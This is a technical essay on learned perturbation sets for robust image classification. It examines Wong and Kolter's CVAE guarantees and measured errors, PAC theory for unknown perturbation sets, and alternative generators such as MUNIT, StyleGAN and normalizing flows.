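Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that S(x) contains a neighbour of x̃. A squared error of 3.5 is an ℓ2 distance of 1.9, nearly four times the usual radius for pixel noise on CIFAR-10. A classifier could label every member of S(x) correctly and still get the real photograph x̃ wrong, if it is sensitive to the difference between x̃ and that neighbour. To rule this out, a defender would have to surround every member with a ball of pixel noise of radius 1.9 and train on the enlarged set.

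### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 covers random draws. Let u come from a standard normal distribution truncated at radius r. Under the same assumption,

E‖g(μ(x) + σ(x)u, x) − x̃‖² ≤ δH,

where δ is the value from Theorem 1 and H is a constant that grows exponentially with r and the K_i.

Assumption 1 bounds the average error over draws from the posterior, but Theorem 2 concerns the average over draws from the prior. The proof obtains the prior average by weighting each posterior draw by the ratio of prior to posterior density at that point. If this ratio never exceeds H inside the ball, the weighted average is at most H times the unweighted average. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the truncation.

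The exponential comes from this ratio. With one dial, a prior centred at 0 and a posterior centred at 1, both with standard deviation 1, the prior density is 33 times the posterior density at −3 and 665 times at −6. If training on this pair almost never samples −6, the decoder can return nonsense there with almost no effect on the objective. Without the truncation, the ratio would be unbounded.

The full proof bounds the ratio in each latent dimension separately and multiplies the results, so H is a product of about 500 factors. Wong and Kolter's explicit formula for these factors contains small errors, such as subtracting K where the argument supports subtracting only zero, but they don't affect the reasoning.

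H can be estimated from the same test averages. If the posterior is as wide as the prior in every dimension, the whole KL divergence comes from the shift in the mean, and the largest ratio inside the ball is exp(r‖d‖ + ½‖d‖²). With r = 22.6 and ‖d‖ = 11.8, this is a number with 146 digits, and multiplying separate bounds for each dimension gives an even larger one. Two images with colour values between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 3,072 in squared error, so Theorem 2 gives no useful bound for this model. The case for drawing training images from the set therefore has to rest on measured errors.

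Wong and Kolter consider some gap between the theorems desirable. Theorem 1 concerns the member of the set closest to x̃, and Theorem 2 concerns a typical member. In a varied set, a typical member should differ from any particular x̃, since a random corruption of a frog photograph will seldom look like its foggy copy.

### Why the two limits exclude each other

Both theorems look strongest in the limit where the KL divergence is zero and reconstruction is perfect. Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may be unable to reach this limit because the encoder's distribution differs from the true posterior. There is also a more basic obstacle that a better encoder would not remove.

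If the KL divergence is zero for every pair, the latent vector carries no information about the change, and the best the decoder can do is return an average of the changed versions. Suppose the training data contain two changed versions of the same photograph, one with every value raised by 0.2 and the other with every value lowered by 0.2. Their average is the unchanged photograph, which has a squared error of 3,072 × 0.2², or about 123, for each version. Both limits can hold together only if x determines x̃ completely, in which case no set is needed.

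### Changes outside the pairs

Anyone who has a pair can check whether it satisfies Assumption 1 by running the encoder and decoder. But they could then measure directly how close the set comes to x̃, without the theorem. The theorem instead explains why CVAE training should produce sets that contain the training changes. Nobody can check the assumption for a change that hasn't been photographed. If the pairs show only fog and blur, the theorems give no reason to expect the set to contain a frog under red light.

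For new images with the same kinds of change, a simple symmetry argument gives a better guarantee than the theorems. The radius comes from the farthest encoding among the corrupted copies of 1,000 validation images. If a new image comes from the same source, each of the 1,001 images is equally likely to have the farthest copy, so the new one has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the radius. The test results roughly agree. Among 120,000 corrupted test images, the farthest encoding was at a distance of 26.6, inside the radius of 28. For the model that Wong and Kolter trained on pairs of corrupted images, the radius was also 28 but the farthest encoding was at 29.6, so at least one test pair fell outside. The argument doesn't apply if the new image has a kind of corruption that the validation images lacked.

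### Members that stray

Theorem 1 ensures that the set is large enough, but neither theorem ensures that it is small enough. Wong and Kolter call the largest error of any member the overapproximation error, and they give an example where a low average error does not limit it. Their function is zero everywhere except a triangular spike at z = 0, which has height a and reaches zero at −1/a² and 1/a². The area under the spike is 1/a, so the average over a standard normal draw is below 1/a. As a grows, the average goes to zero and the maximum goes to infinity.

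With a = 100, the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide, and adds less than 0.004 to the average. If the decoder's error had this shape, the training loss would barely change, yet the set would contain a ruined image. A limit on how fast the decoder's output can change with z would rule out such narrow spikes, but the theorems apply to any decoder.

Wong and Kolter do not try to minimise the overapproximation error, because a correct set can have a large one. For example, a digit rotated 45 degrees to the left and the same digit rotated 45 degrees to the right are both legitimate members of a set, but the squared error between them is large. Squared error therefore cannot distinguish a legitimate but distant member from a ruined image in the set.

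The training objective does not use labels, so the theorems cannot guarantee that every image in S(x) has the same label as x. Robust accuracy assumes that every image does. People have to judge this by looking at the images, particularly the worst cases that a search finds.

### Learning when the set is unknown

Another line of theory, which uses the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, concerns what a training algorithm can achieve without being given the right set. The algorithm, or learner, receives random labelled images and must, with high probability, return a classifier whose robust error is close to the lowest in some class of classifiers. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of images that its members can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that call an image "day" if its average brightness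 exceeds a threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can label the darker of two images "day" and the brighter one "night".

Most results assume the set is known. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), for example, defines learnability for a class of classifiers together with a fixed map from each image to its set. In this setting, a large set need not require more data. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a bound on the number of training examples that is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error, regardless of set size. An earlier bound for finite sets grew with the logarithm of the set size. The algorithm behind the new bound repeatedly calls a routine that minimises the worst-case error on a sample, which requires knowing the set.

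At the other extreme, the learner knows nothing about the set but can query an attacker. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled image, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on the whole set or returns a member that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that a class of classifiers is learnable this way if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force by choosing each image after seeing the learner's last answer, while keeping at least one classifier in the class consistent with all the labels.

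This condition excludes even brightness thresholds if brightness can take any real value, since the opponent can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold and force a mistake each time. In real image files, the average of 3,072 values with 256 levels each can take only 783,361 different values, so the opponent can force only 19 mistakes. But the bounds grow with the Littlestone dimension, and even a finite dimension can be far too large for practical use.

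The perfect oracle is also an idealisation. Montasser and colleagues point out that someone has to program the set into it, and that a perfect search is intractable even for simple sets. They also give a guarantee for imperfect attackers, which covers future attacks from the same attacker provided it does not adapt.

Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, work between these extremes. Their learner knows a collection of candidate sets that includes the true one. The easiest case is when any two candidates can be ranked, meaning that if a classifier in the class is not robust on an image under the smaller candidate, it is also not robust on that image under the larger one. Balls of different radii satisfy this, and so do the sets that one fixed generator produces at different values of ε.

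For such a collection, they prove that any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable from clean labelled images alone, as long as some classifier in the class has zero robust error under the true set. The learner looks for the largest candidate set over which some classifier still makes no mistakes on the sample. That candidate is at least as large as the true set, so a classifier that is robust over it is also robust over the true set. In the brightness example, with a day photograph averaging 0.5 and a night photograph averaging 0.25, the two sets first meet at ε = 3.33, where both reach an average of 0.333. A learner that puts the threshold at 0.333 is right for every smaller radius, without learning which radius is true. The sample bound grows as d·2ᵈ for VC dimension d, which already exceeds 30 billion for d = 30, so the theorem guarantees little for neural networks of practical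 size.

Without the promise of zero robust error, clean images are not enough. Lechner and colleagues prove this with three points, which can be pictured as a day scene, a dusk scene and a night scene. A quarter of the clean images show the day scene and the rest show the night scene. Under both candidate sets, the day scene can darken into the dusk scene. Under the larger set, the night scene can also brighten into it. If the smaller set is true, the classifier should label dusk "day" and will make no errors. If the larger set is true, it should label dusk "night", which gives an error rate of a quarter, because labeling it "day" would give an error rate of three-quarters. Clean images never show the dusk scene, so it is impossible to tell from any number of them which set is true.

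One query to an attack oracle shows which set is true. The learner submits the night scene and the classifier that labels dusk "day", and the oracle returns the dusk scene only if the larger set is true. Lechner and colleagues prove that with an oracle, finite VC dimension is enough for any ranked collection, even without the promise. It is also enough for a finite union of ranked collections, such as several generators each with an unknown radius. Clean images alone are not enough for some unions of two ranked collections, even with the promise. If the candidates have too little structure, an oracle is not enough either.

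Such an oracle is hard to find for learned perturbation sets. PGD in the latent space of a fitted generator can only return members of the fitted set, so it gives no information about real changes that the generator can't produce. An oracle for real lighting would be something like a team that searches with lamps and cameras for conditions that make the classifier fail.

Lechner and colleagues also let the classifier abstain. Under their loss, abstaining on a changed image carries no penalty, while abstaining on a clean one counts as an error. Finite unions of ranked collections then become learnable from clean images alone, if some classifier has zero robust error. The learner trains one classifier per collection and answers only where they all agree. This loss suits deliberate attacks, where detecting the manipulation is a success, but it suits weather badly, because it would not penalize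 a driving system for declining to answer whenever there is fog.

Paired images also give information about the true set. In the dusk example, one recorded pair of the night scene and its dusk version would show that the larger set is the true one. The nearest formal model is in Ashkezari's *Robust Online Learning* (2026). In each round the learner sees a perturbed input, predicts its label and then receives the clean input and the correct label, so every round ends with a pair. If the true set belongs to a known finite family, the bounds grow only with the logarithm of the family's size. A neural generator with n parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power 32n different sets. The natural logarithm of that is about 22n, so a bound of this kind would be proportional to the number of parameters. It would hold only if some setting of the parameters reproduced the true set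 exactly, whereas Theorem 1 gives the weaker guarantee that a CVAE comes within δ of the recorded images.

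## How well does the set match real lighting and weather?

The theorems do not show how close a particular trained set comes to real changes, so Wong and Kolter measured this in 2020 with four numbers. Each is a squared difference between a recorded image x̃ and members of S(x), averaged over all colour values and test pairs.

### The four measurements

To compute the encoder approximation error, the program converts the posterior encoder's mean for the pair to a normalised latent vector u, shortens u to length ε if it is longer, and decodes it. The error is the squared difference between the decoded output and x̃.

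The PGD approximation error comes from a search that starts at the same u and takes 50 steps, each a twentieth of the radius long, in the direction that brings the output closer to x̃. Both errors are upper bounds on the true approximation error, because the ball may contain a u that produces a closer image but that both the encoder and the search miss.

The program estimates the expected approximation error by drawing five latent vectors from the truncated normal distribution, decoding them and averaging their errors. Five draws are enough because the average also runs over the whole test set.

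The over-approximation error is estimated with the opposite search, which starts at a random point and takes 50 steps looking for the member of the set that differs most from x̃. This search can also fail to find that member, so the true maximum may be higher.

The brightness generator from the first section can illustrate all four errors. Its dial u can turn a uniform grey image at 0.5 into any grey from 0.35 to 0.65. Let x̃ be the same image at 0.6, which needs u = 2. If the encoder returned 1.8, the output would be 0.59 and the encoder error 0.0001. The search would move u to 2 and bring the error to zero. Random draws of u give greys scattered around 0.5, so the expected error is 0.012. The grey in the set farthest from x̃ is 0.35, so the over-approximation error is 0.0625.

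### A test with a known answer

An ℓp ball or a range of rotations has zero approximation error by definition, so a learned copy can only be worse. Wong and Kolter measured how much worse with their MNIST models of rotated, scaled and shifted digits and of ℓ∞ noise of at most 0.3 per pixel.

| Change | Model | Radius ε | Encoder error | PGD error | Expected error | Over-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
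| Rotation, scale, shift | Fresh changes throughout | 14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Rotation, scale, shift | One fixed copy per digit | 14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Rotation, scale, shift | Five fixed copies per digit | 14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| ℓ∞ noise | Fully connected | 28 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| ℓ∞ noise | Convolutional | 29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

These errors can't be in units where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. Noise of at most 0.3 adds a squared error of at most 0.09 per pixel, so a model that returned the clean digit would easily beat both noise models. The digits were probably standardised first, a common step that divides MNIST pixels by about 0.31 and so multiplies squared errors by about 10.5. If the noise was uniform, returning the clean digit would then give a squared error of about 0.32 per pixel.

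By this measure, the noise models are poor. Their random draws score 0.32, no better than the clean digit, and the best members the search found are only 15 to 21% closer. The models of rotation, scale and shift do much better, with a PGD error of 0.11, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10% of the original pixel range.

Even there, the search probably missed reconstructions with lower error, since the decoder's error was only 0.04 when it received random draws from the encoder's distribution for each pair. A digit turned the wrong way overlaps little with its target, so a small turn may hardly change the error, and the gradient is then little help in finding the right angle.

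The two noise models had nearly the same approximation error, but the farthest members of the fully connected model's set had an error of 0.65, against 0.35 for the convolutional model's. Wong and Kolter think the convolutional layers probably limit the size of the set.

### Corruptions and lighting

Real lighting and weather changes have no formula to compare the learned set with, so the comparison uses recorded test images. The last column below gives the reconstruction error, computed with a random draw from the encoder's distribution.

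| Set | Radius ε | Encoder error | PGD error | Expected error | Over-approximation error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, clean to corrupted | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 0.0006 |
| CIFAR-10-C, any to any | 34 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.20 | 0.0008 |
| CIFAR-10-C, corrupted to corrupted | 28 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.17 | 0.0009 |
| Lighting, 125 × 187 pixels | 17 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 | 0.0040 |
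| Lighting, 250 × 375 pixels | 25 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.27 | 0.0042 |
| Lighting, 500 × 750 pixels | 21 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.33 | 0.0055 |

For lighting, the table differs from Wong and Kolter's, where the headings for expected and over-approximation error appear to be swapped. As printed, the average error over random draws would be larger than the maximum error. Their summary of all the experiments also lists 0.049 as the expected error for lighting.

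If colour values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.006 has a square root of 0.077, which means a typical difference of about 8% of the brightness range. That is 20 steps on the 255-step scale of an image file, or two and a half times the usual ℓ∞ radius. A difference this large is visible, though most objects remain easy to recognise. The lighting model's typical difference rises to 9% at the middle size and to between 9 and 10% at the largest.

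The CIFAR-10-C entry looks wrong because the search started from the encoder's answer at 0.005 and ended at 0.006. A search that kept its best point could not end worse than it started. The steps have a fixed length of 1.4, so the search can overshoot a good starting point and fail to converge. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the lower one is tighter, and Wong and Kolter use 0.005 as their headline figure.

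The true approximation error on CIFAR-10-C is probably much lower still. For a pair whose encoded mean is at the median distance of 3.9 from the centre, a random draw from the encoder's distribution lies about 23 from the centre, assuming this distribution is no wider than the prior. Such draws are therefore inside the ball of radius 28. Their average error is 0.0006, so the ball probably contains copies several times closer than those the search found.

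The encoder error matters when choosing the radius because the radius rule guarantees only that the encoder's means lie inside the ball. For lighting at the largest size, these means decode to images with an error of 0.060, worse than the 0.048 for a random draw. The set still contains good copies, since the PGD error is 0.009, but the radius rule doesn't guarantee this.

### What would the clean image score?

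An error of 0.006 is hard to judge without the error of returning x unchanged, which Wong and Kolter do not report. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) describes the ℓ2 size of common corruptions as an order of magnitude above 0.1, or roughly 1. An error of 0.005 per colour value on a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 distance of 3.9. If the corruptions were really of size 1, the clean image would be closer to the corrupted copy than the best member the search found. But that figure is a rough one for corruptions in general, and Wong and Kolter trained only on the highest severity.

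Their expected error allows a better estimate, although they don't make this argument. In the earlier example, a photograph has two equally common changed versions, one 0.2 brighter throughout and one 0.2 darker. Returning the photograph unchanged gives a squared error of 0.04 per colour value for either version. A random draw from a perfect generator matches the recorded version half the time and is off by 0.4 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.08. In general, if the draws follow the same distribution as the real changes, their expected squared error is twice that of the best fixed guess. The clean image is one fixed guess, so its error is at least as large as the best one's.

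Returning the clean image gives an error of at least about 0.0145, half of the CIFAR-10-C figure of 0.029. The closest known member of the set has about a third of that error or less.

For lighting, the estimate is more direct because the starting photograph is itself a random choice among the 25 lighting conditions, as a draw from a perfect generator would be. Returning it unchanged should therefore give about the same error as a random draw, 0.049. The search reduces the error to 0.006, about an eighth as much.

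Both estimates depend on how much the generator's draws vary. The set should be rated higher if the draws vary less than real changes do, because the clean image is then a worse match than estimated, and lower if they vary more.

Squared error is also a crude measure of how well a generator reproduces weather or lighting. If snowflakes cover 2% of a picture and each is 0.5 brighter than what it hides, a generator that left out every flake would have an error of 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, the same as the CIFAR-10-C figure. In a photograph of a room, an error of 0.006 could come from a faint difference everywhere, or from a missing shadow that leaves every value off by 0.3 over a fifteenth of the picture.

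Other distances, such as LPIPS, may suit the purpose better. LPIPS compares a trained neural network's activations on two images instead of comparing their pixels. According to *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, a network's error rate on CIFAR-10-C correlates more closely with LPIPS than with ℓ2 distance, and LPIPS also rises more steadily with corruption severity.

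### Where each corruption lies in the set

Each of the 12 corruption types in the CIFAR-10-C set has its own range of distances from the centre of the latent ball. Wong and Kolter test their classifiers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these distances, which are 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2.

Even radius 5 leaves out snow, frost and fog, so a classifier's score at radius 2.7 or 3.9 mostly measures how well it handles blur, compression and other mild changes. Radius 10.2 still leaves out a quarter of all pairs, equal to the number of pairs in three corruption types.

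Random detail probably explains the order. Snow, frost, fog, elastic distortion and glass blur differ each time the program runs, and the latent vector has to describe each particular pattern. JPEG compression always changes a given image in the same way. By the KL formula, a pair encoded at distance d from the centre needs at least ½d² nats of information, which is 7.6 nats (11 bits) at the median distance and 52 nats (75 bits) at a distance of 10.2. Distance therefore grows with the amount of random detail in a corruption and need not match how much the corruption harms a classifier. A severe loss of contrast takes very little information to describe.

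Lighter weather may lie closer to the centre of the latent space. Wong and Kolter interpolated there from fog to defocus blur to pixelation, and the intermediate images were plausible. So the ball of radius 5 may contain a thin fog, although the generator trained only on thick fog. CIFAR-10-C includes the four milder severities, so it would be easy to measure how close the set comes to them, but Wong and Kolter don't report doing so.

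In the lighting set, three-quarters of the pairs lie within 8.81 of the centre, but the radius has to be nearly twice that, 17, to include the rest.

### Photographs and programs

The 0.006 for lighting and the 0.005 for corruptions are evidence about different things. The lighting figure compares the set with real photographs of 30 scenes left out of training. It shows that the generator can relight new rooms, as long as the light comes from the same kind of bounced flash as in training.

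The corruption figure measures how closely the set matches corruptions generated by a program. Each corruption type supplies a twelfth of the pairs, so even if snow, frost and fog accounted for all the error, their average error could not exceed about 0.02, a typical difference of 14%. The set therefore reproduces programmed snow, frost and fog fairly well on images 32 pixels wide. Wong and Kolter did not test it on photographs of real weather.

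It is also unknown how close the set comes to a corruption it was not fitted to. Wong and Kolter held back Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation to test their classifiers, but they give no approximation error for these three types. Spatter would have been a useful test because it is one of the weather corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

### Unwanted members

The over-approximation errors in the table are large. An error of 0.17 corresponds to a typical difference of 41% of the brightness range, and the 0.33 for lighting at the largest size corresponds to 57%. Part of this is legitimate, since a dark room and a brightly lit one differ a lot. Judging the rest requires looking at the images.

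An attack by Locus Lab at radius 11 turned one frog photograph into a blurred frog that an ordinary classifier labelled "cat". The blurred frog is the kind of image the set is meant to contain. Wong and Kolter also think the worst-case corruptions they show for their adversarially trained classifier, at radius 10.2, look reasonable.

The lighting set does worse at its full radius, where dark shadows begin to hide objects. The classifier has to identify materials, and in deep enough shadow wood looks the same as fabric. In a lightly shaded area, a person would infer the material from its surroundings, and it's fair to expect a classifier to do the same. Once the shadow covers a whole object, the image may no longer contain enough information to determine the label.

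Unrecognisable images in a perturbation set distort the measured robust accuracy. In the extreme case, every CIFAR-10 image's perturbation set would contain the same black rectangle. A classifier can give that rectangle only one label, so it would fail the worst-case test on images from the other nine classes. Its robust accuracy could then not exceed 10%, even if it labelled every recognisable image correctly.

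Blank images in the set also harm adversarial training, because the inner search returns the image with the highest loss. On a blank image, the best a classifier can do is give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. The search will return the blank image over any recognisable one with a lower loss. Training then teaches the classifier to give the classes equal probabilities on blank images, instead of teaching it to classify difficult but realistic ones.

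A smaller radius removes some of these members, but the drawback differs between the two sets. Reducing the lighting radius from 17 to 8.81 still keeps three-quarters of the recorded pairs. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar cut to the 75th percentile removes much of the weather, which is often the reason for building the set. Wong and Kolter judged the worst cases by eye and did not have other people label them. A defender could find out how large the radius can safely be by showing people the worst-case images at several radii and counting how often they still give the original label.

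### Relighting since 2020

Learned relighting has improved a great deal on the same photographs. In *PIXLRelight*, Farinha and Clark (2026) trained a network of about 640 million parameters on three collections of paired images, including 985 scenes from the Multi-Illumination dataset. They tested it on that dataset's 30 test scenes, the same number that Wong and Kolter used from the official test set. Their network reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.18 dB, while five other recent methods scored between 15.02 and 19.38 dB.

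The ratio is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so 29.18 dB corresponds to an error of about 0.0012. The 2020 model's error of 0.006 corresponds to 22.2 dB. That error is about five times larger, but two differences make the comparison unfair.

First, Farinha and Clark rescale each colour channel of each output to fit the target before scoring. An output with the right shadows but half the right brightness would therefore score as well as one with the right brightness. A classifier receives the image without that correction, and Wong and Kolter applied no such correction.

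The second difference is the amount of information about the new lighting. A separate network splits the target photograph into three maps: the surface colour, the diffuse light falling on it, and a remainder for highlights and transparency. Multiplying the first two maps and adding the third gives back the target photograph, apart from errors in the split. At 512 × 341 pixels, the maps hold about 1.6 million numbers, compared with 256 in the latent vector of the 2020 model. The test is therefore closest to the 2020 model's reconstruction error, for which the encoder is also given the target. That error was 0.0040, or 24 dB, on smaller images.

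The 2026 result still shows that much of the earlier error was avoidable. Farinha and Clark predict a gain and an offset for each pixel of the original photograph, so fine detail carries over and the network learns only the change in lighting. Predicting the new image directly lowered the score by 1.41 dB, and removing the branch that analyses the original photograph lowered it by 3.36 dB. Both weakened versions still beat all five rivals, which Farinha and Clark attribute mainly to training on paired photographs. That supports learning from pairs, although the rivals had no further training on these flash photographs. On six other rooms, photographed from a tripod under everyday lighting, their method still led by 8 to 9 dB in each scene.

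These scores do not yet describe a perturbation set. In normal use, a person places lamps in a rough 3D reconstruction of the scene, and a rendering program computes the three maps. Farinha and Clark tried this on 20 photographs with five lighting set-ups each, but had no real photographs under the new lighting to compare the results with. Measuring an approximation error would require limiting the lamps' positions and strengths, then searching for the arrangement that best reproduces a real photograph.

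*WildRelight* (2026) comes closer to what such a test needs. It is a benchmark of real scenes, each captured several times. Every capture comes with a measured environment map, which records the light arriving from each direction, so the description of the light doesn't have to come from the target photograph. The benchmark is small, with 22 scenes for training, 3 for validation and 5 for testing. An environment map also treats all light as coming from far away, so it suits a street better than a room with a desk lamp.

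### Weather in front of a real camera

For weather, the most comparable scores on real photographs are for removing rain and snow rather than adding them. Xu and colleagues reached 22.51 dB on removal, which corresponds to an error of about 0.0056, close to that of the 2020 lighting model. Adding snow is a different problem, so the number does not carry over directly. But a snow generator would have to work with the same misaligned pairs, and unless it also learned to move the leaves, no member of its set could match x̃ exactly.

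The WeatherBench pairs use machine-made rain, snow and haze, which avoids most of this movement. One could fit a generator to most of those scenes, then search its set for the closest member to each photograph from the rest. The distances to those closest members would show how well the set matches outdoor scenes. Wong and Kolter could measure this only for programmed weather.

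## Would another kind of generative model do better?

Wong and Kolter measured approximation errors for one kind of generator, a fairly small CVAE. Some other generative models produce far more convincing pictures, but worst-case search requires more than realism.

The search needs a region of latent space with a meaningful centre and size, because that region defines the perturbation set. It also needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the latent vector. Each call to the generator must take little compute, since adversarial training on 50,000 images with ten search steps makes half a million calls in every pass through the data. Finally, researchers need a way to check whether a given real image lies inside the region, because otherwise high robust accuracy is no evidence of robustness to real changes.

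The CVAE meets all of these requirements reasonably well, since its radius comes from real pairs, its decoder runs in a single pass and its encoder maps any pair to a latent vector. Its main drawback is that it needs paired images, which most of the alternatives do not.

### Two collections instead of pairs

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, fit a generator to two unpaired collections, such as traffic signs in sunshine and traffic signs in snow. The same sign doesn't have to appear in both, so photographers don't need a tripod or a weather machine. Cars that move between shots do no harm, because training doesn't compare the shots pixel by pixel.

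The generator takes a clean image and a short vector that Robey and colleagues call the nuisance parameter, which has the same role as the CVAE's latent vector. A nuisance is anything that changes the picture without changing the label. Training asks that the generated images, taken together, follow the same distribution as the snowy collection:

minimise over g the distance between P_snow and the distribution of g(z, x),

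where x is a random sunny image and z is a random draw from a simple distribution.

This condition applies to whole collections, so it doesn't determine how each image should change. If both collections are half frogs and half trucks, a generator could satisfy it perfectly by turning every frog into a snowy truck and every truck into a snowy frog. Collections with different proportions are worse because the condition then requires errors. If 50% of the sunny pictures but 70% of the snowy ones show frogs, the generator must turn at least two-fifths of the sunny pictures without frogs into pictures of frogs. Pairs rule out both failures because each output has to match a particular photograph.

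Robey and colleagues rely on the design of the network to prevent such swaps. They use MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), which has two autoencoders and two generative adversarial networks (GANs), one of each per collection. An autoencoder compresses an image into a code and learns to rebuild the image from it. In MUNIT the code has two parts: a semantic code, which should hold what the picture shows, and a nuisance code, which should hold the weather or the light. To put snow on a sunny sign, MUNIT keeps the sign's semantic code, chooses a new nuisance code, and passes both to the decoder for snowy images. The GAN pushes the results towards realism by training a second network to distinguish generated snowy pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that this network classifies as real. MUNIT learns to translate in both directions, but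 Robey and colleagues use only the direction from clean to changed.

The separate semantic code makes a swap less likely, but the generator trains on unlabelled images, so its training includes no check that a frog stays a frog. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats this as a restriction on which generators the method may use.

Researchers choose the size of the nuisance space rather than measure it. In 2020 Robey and colleagues used a square from −1 to 1 for one brightness model and an eight-dimensional cube from 0 to 1 for a gallery of others. The thesis uses two dimensions with a standard normal distribution. No rule like Wong and Kolter's radius rule connects any of these choices to real changes.

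The space also has no built-in centre at the clean image. The gradient search in the thesis starts at the zero vector, but every output is supposed to look like it belongs to the snowy collection, so zero gives some snowy version of the sign. Zero is also a corner of the cube from 0 to 1. Shrinking the region around it would reduce the variety of the snow, but not necessarily the amount. The centre of Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10-C set need not be the clean image either, but their encoder shows where each real corruption lies, so anyone can check what a radius in that model means.

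A two-dimensional latent space is easy to search. A grid of 21 values per dimension takes only 441 calls, so gradients are hardly needed. But two latent values probably cannot reproduce a particular photograph. The CIFAR-10-C encoder needed about 100 bits for a typical corruption. Two values can set how heavy the snow is, but a smooth decoder is unlikely to place every flake correctly from them. The output may look like real snow without coming close to the snow in any recorded image, so it would probably fail a check against real pairs.

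*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reused this generator design on traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels and compared training times for three ways to choose the nuisance code. A single random draw needs one call to the generator, the worst of ten random draws needs ten, and a ten-step gradient search needs ten calls with gradients. Training took longest with gradient search, followed by the worst of ten and then the single draw, but even the single draw took longer than ordinary adversarial training with ten steps of pixel search. The classifier had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so one call to the generator evidently took longer than ten passes through the classifier. With a larger classifier, the generator would account for a smaller share of the training time.

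The approach has practical advantages that paired images don't offer. Robey and colleagues applied generators fitted to one dataset to images from others, and chained generators together to produce two kinds of change at once. They left the comparison of translation networks to future research, so it is still unclear from their work whether MUNIT is the best choice.

### Borrowing the style of another image

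Some generators need only one collection of images. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. StyleGAN converts random numbers into a set of "styles", then builds the image from coarse to fine resolution with a style at each level. Coarse styles control features such as pose, and fine styles mainly control the colour scheme. Combining the coarse styles of one face with the fine styles of another gives the first face with different colouring.

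Gowal and colleagues define the perturbation set as all images that keep the coarse styles of x and take fine styles from elsewhere. This assumes that fine styles never affect the label. The assumption is plausible for detecting smiles but would fail for detecting make-up, which their method changes. It would also be risky for Wong and Kolter's lighting task, where colour helps tell wood from fabric.

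Gowal and colleagues find the styles for a photograph by starting from the average styles and adjusting them by gradient descent until the output matches the photograph, both in its pixels and in the activations of a pretrained image classifier. Several sets of styles can produce the same picture, and only some of them mix well, so a second loss term favours the ones that do. This optimisation runs only once per image, before training of the new classifier begins. Checking whether a real changed image belongs to the perturbation set would take a similar optimisation over the fine styles, and a failure could mean either that the image is outside the set or that the optimisation got stuck.

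The region is not centred on the clean image. For each training image, the search draws random fine styles, uses the gradient to move each of their values by at most 0.03, and repeats this from five random starts. The 0.03 limits how far the search moves from its random starting point, so it can't be used to judge how much the picture may change.

In 2019, training with adversarially mixed styles improved accuracy on ordinary test photographs. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, a smile detector scored 90.22% after normal training, 90.36% with randomly mixed styles and 92.29% with adversarially chosen ones, which is 21% fewer errors than normal training. Adversarial mixing was also the best method on the three other attributes tested, whereas random mixing was worse than normal training on one of them. These figures measure accuracy on unaltered photographs, not over the whole set of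 perturbations or in fog.

Another of their experiments shows what a search can add when the generator's training data are unbalanced. They coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained a linear classifier to read them.

| Digits used to train StyleGAN | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

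When nearly all of StyleGAN's training digits were red, random draws almost never produced green or blue digits, but the search still found them. Similarly, if only one photograph in a thousand shows dense fog, a generator may learn to make dense fog but produce it so rarely that random augmentation has little effect.

A single collection of images is easy to gather, but it gives the defender little control over which changes the set contains. StyleGAN, for example, learns whatever variation the face images happen to contain. A generator conditioned on named attributes, such as hair colour, gives more control. Gowal and colleagues describe earlier work by Qiu and colleagues that finds adversarial examples by interpolating between such attributes. A fog attribute running from 0 to 1 would give the set an obvious centre and a size that people could interpret. But someone has to label the training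 images, and the set contains only the changes that someone thought to name. A single fog value, for example, can't describe fog that hides only half the road.

### Generators that run backwards

A normalizing flow is a generative network built entirely from reversible steps, so it can turn a latent vector into an image and any image back into exactly one latent vector. If a flow takes the clean image x as a second input, one backward run on a real changed image x̃ gives its latent vector, and x̃ is in the set if that vector's length is at most ε. With the CVAE, the same check requires a search, which gives only an upper bound on the distance from x̃ to the nearest member of the set.

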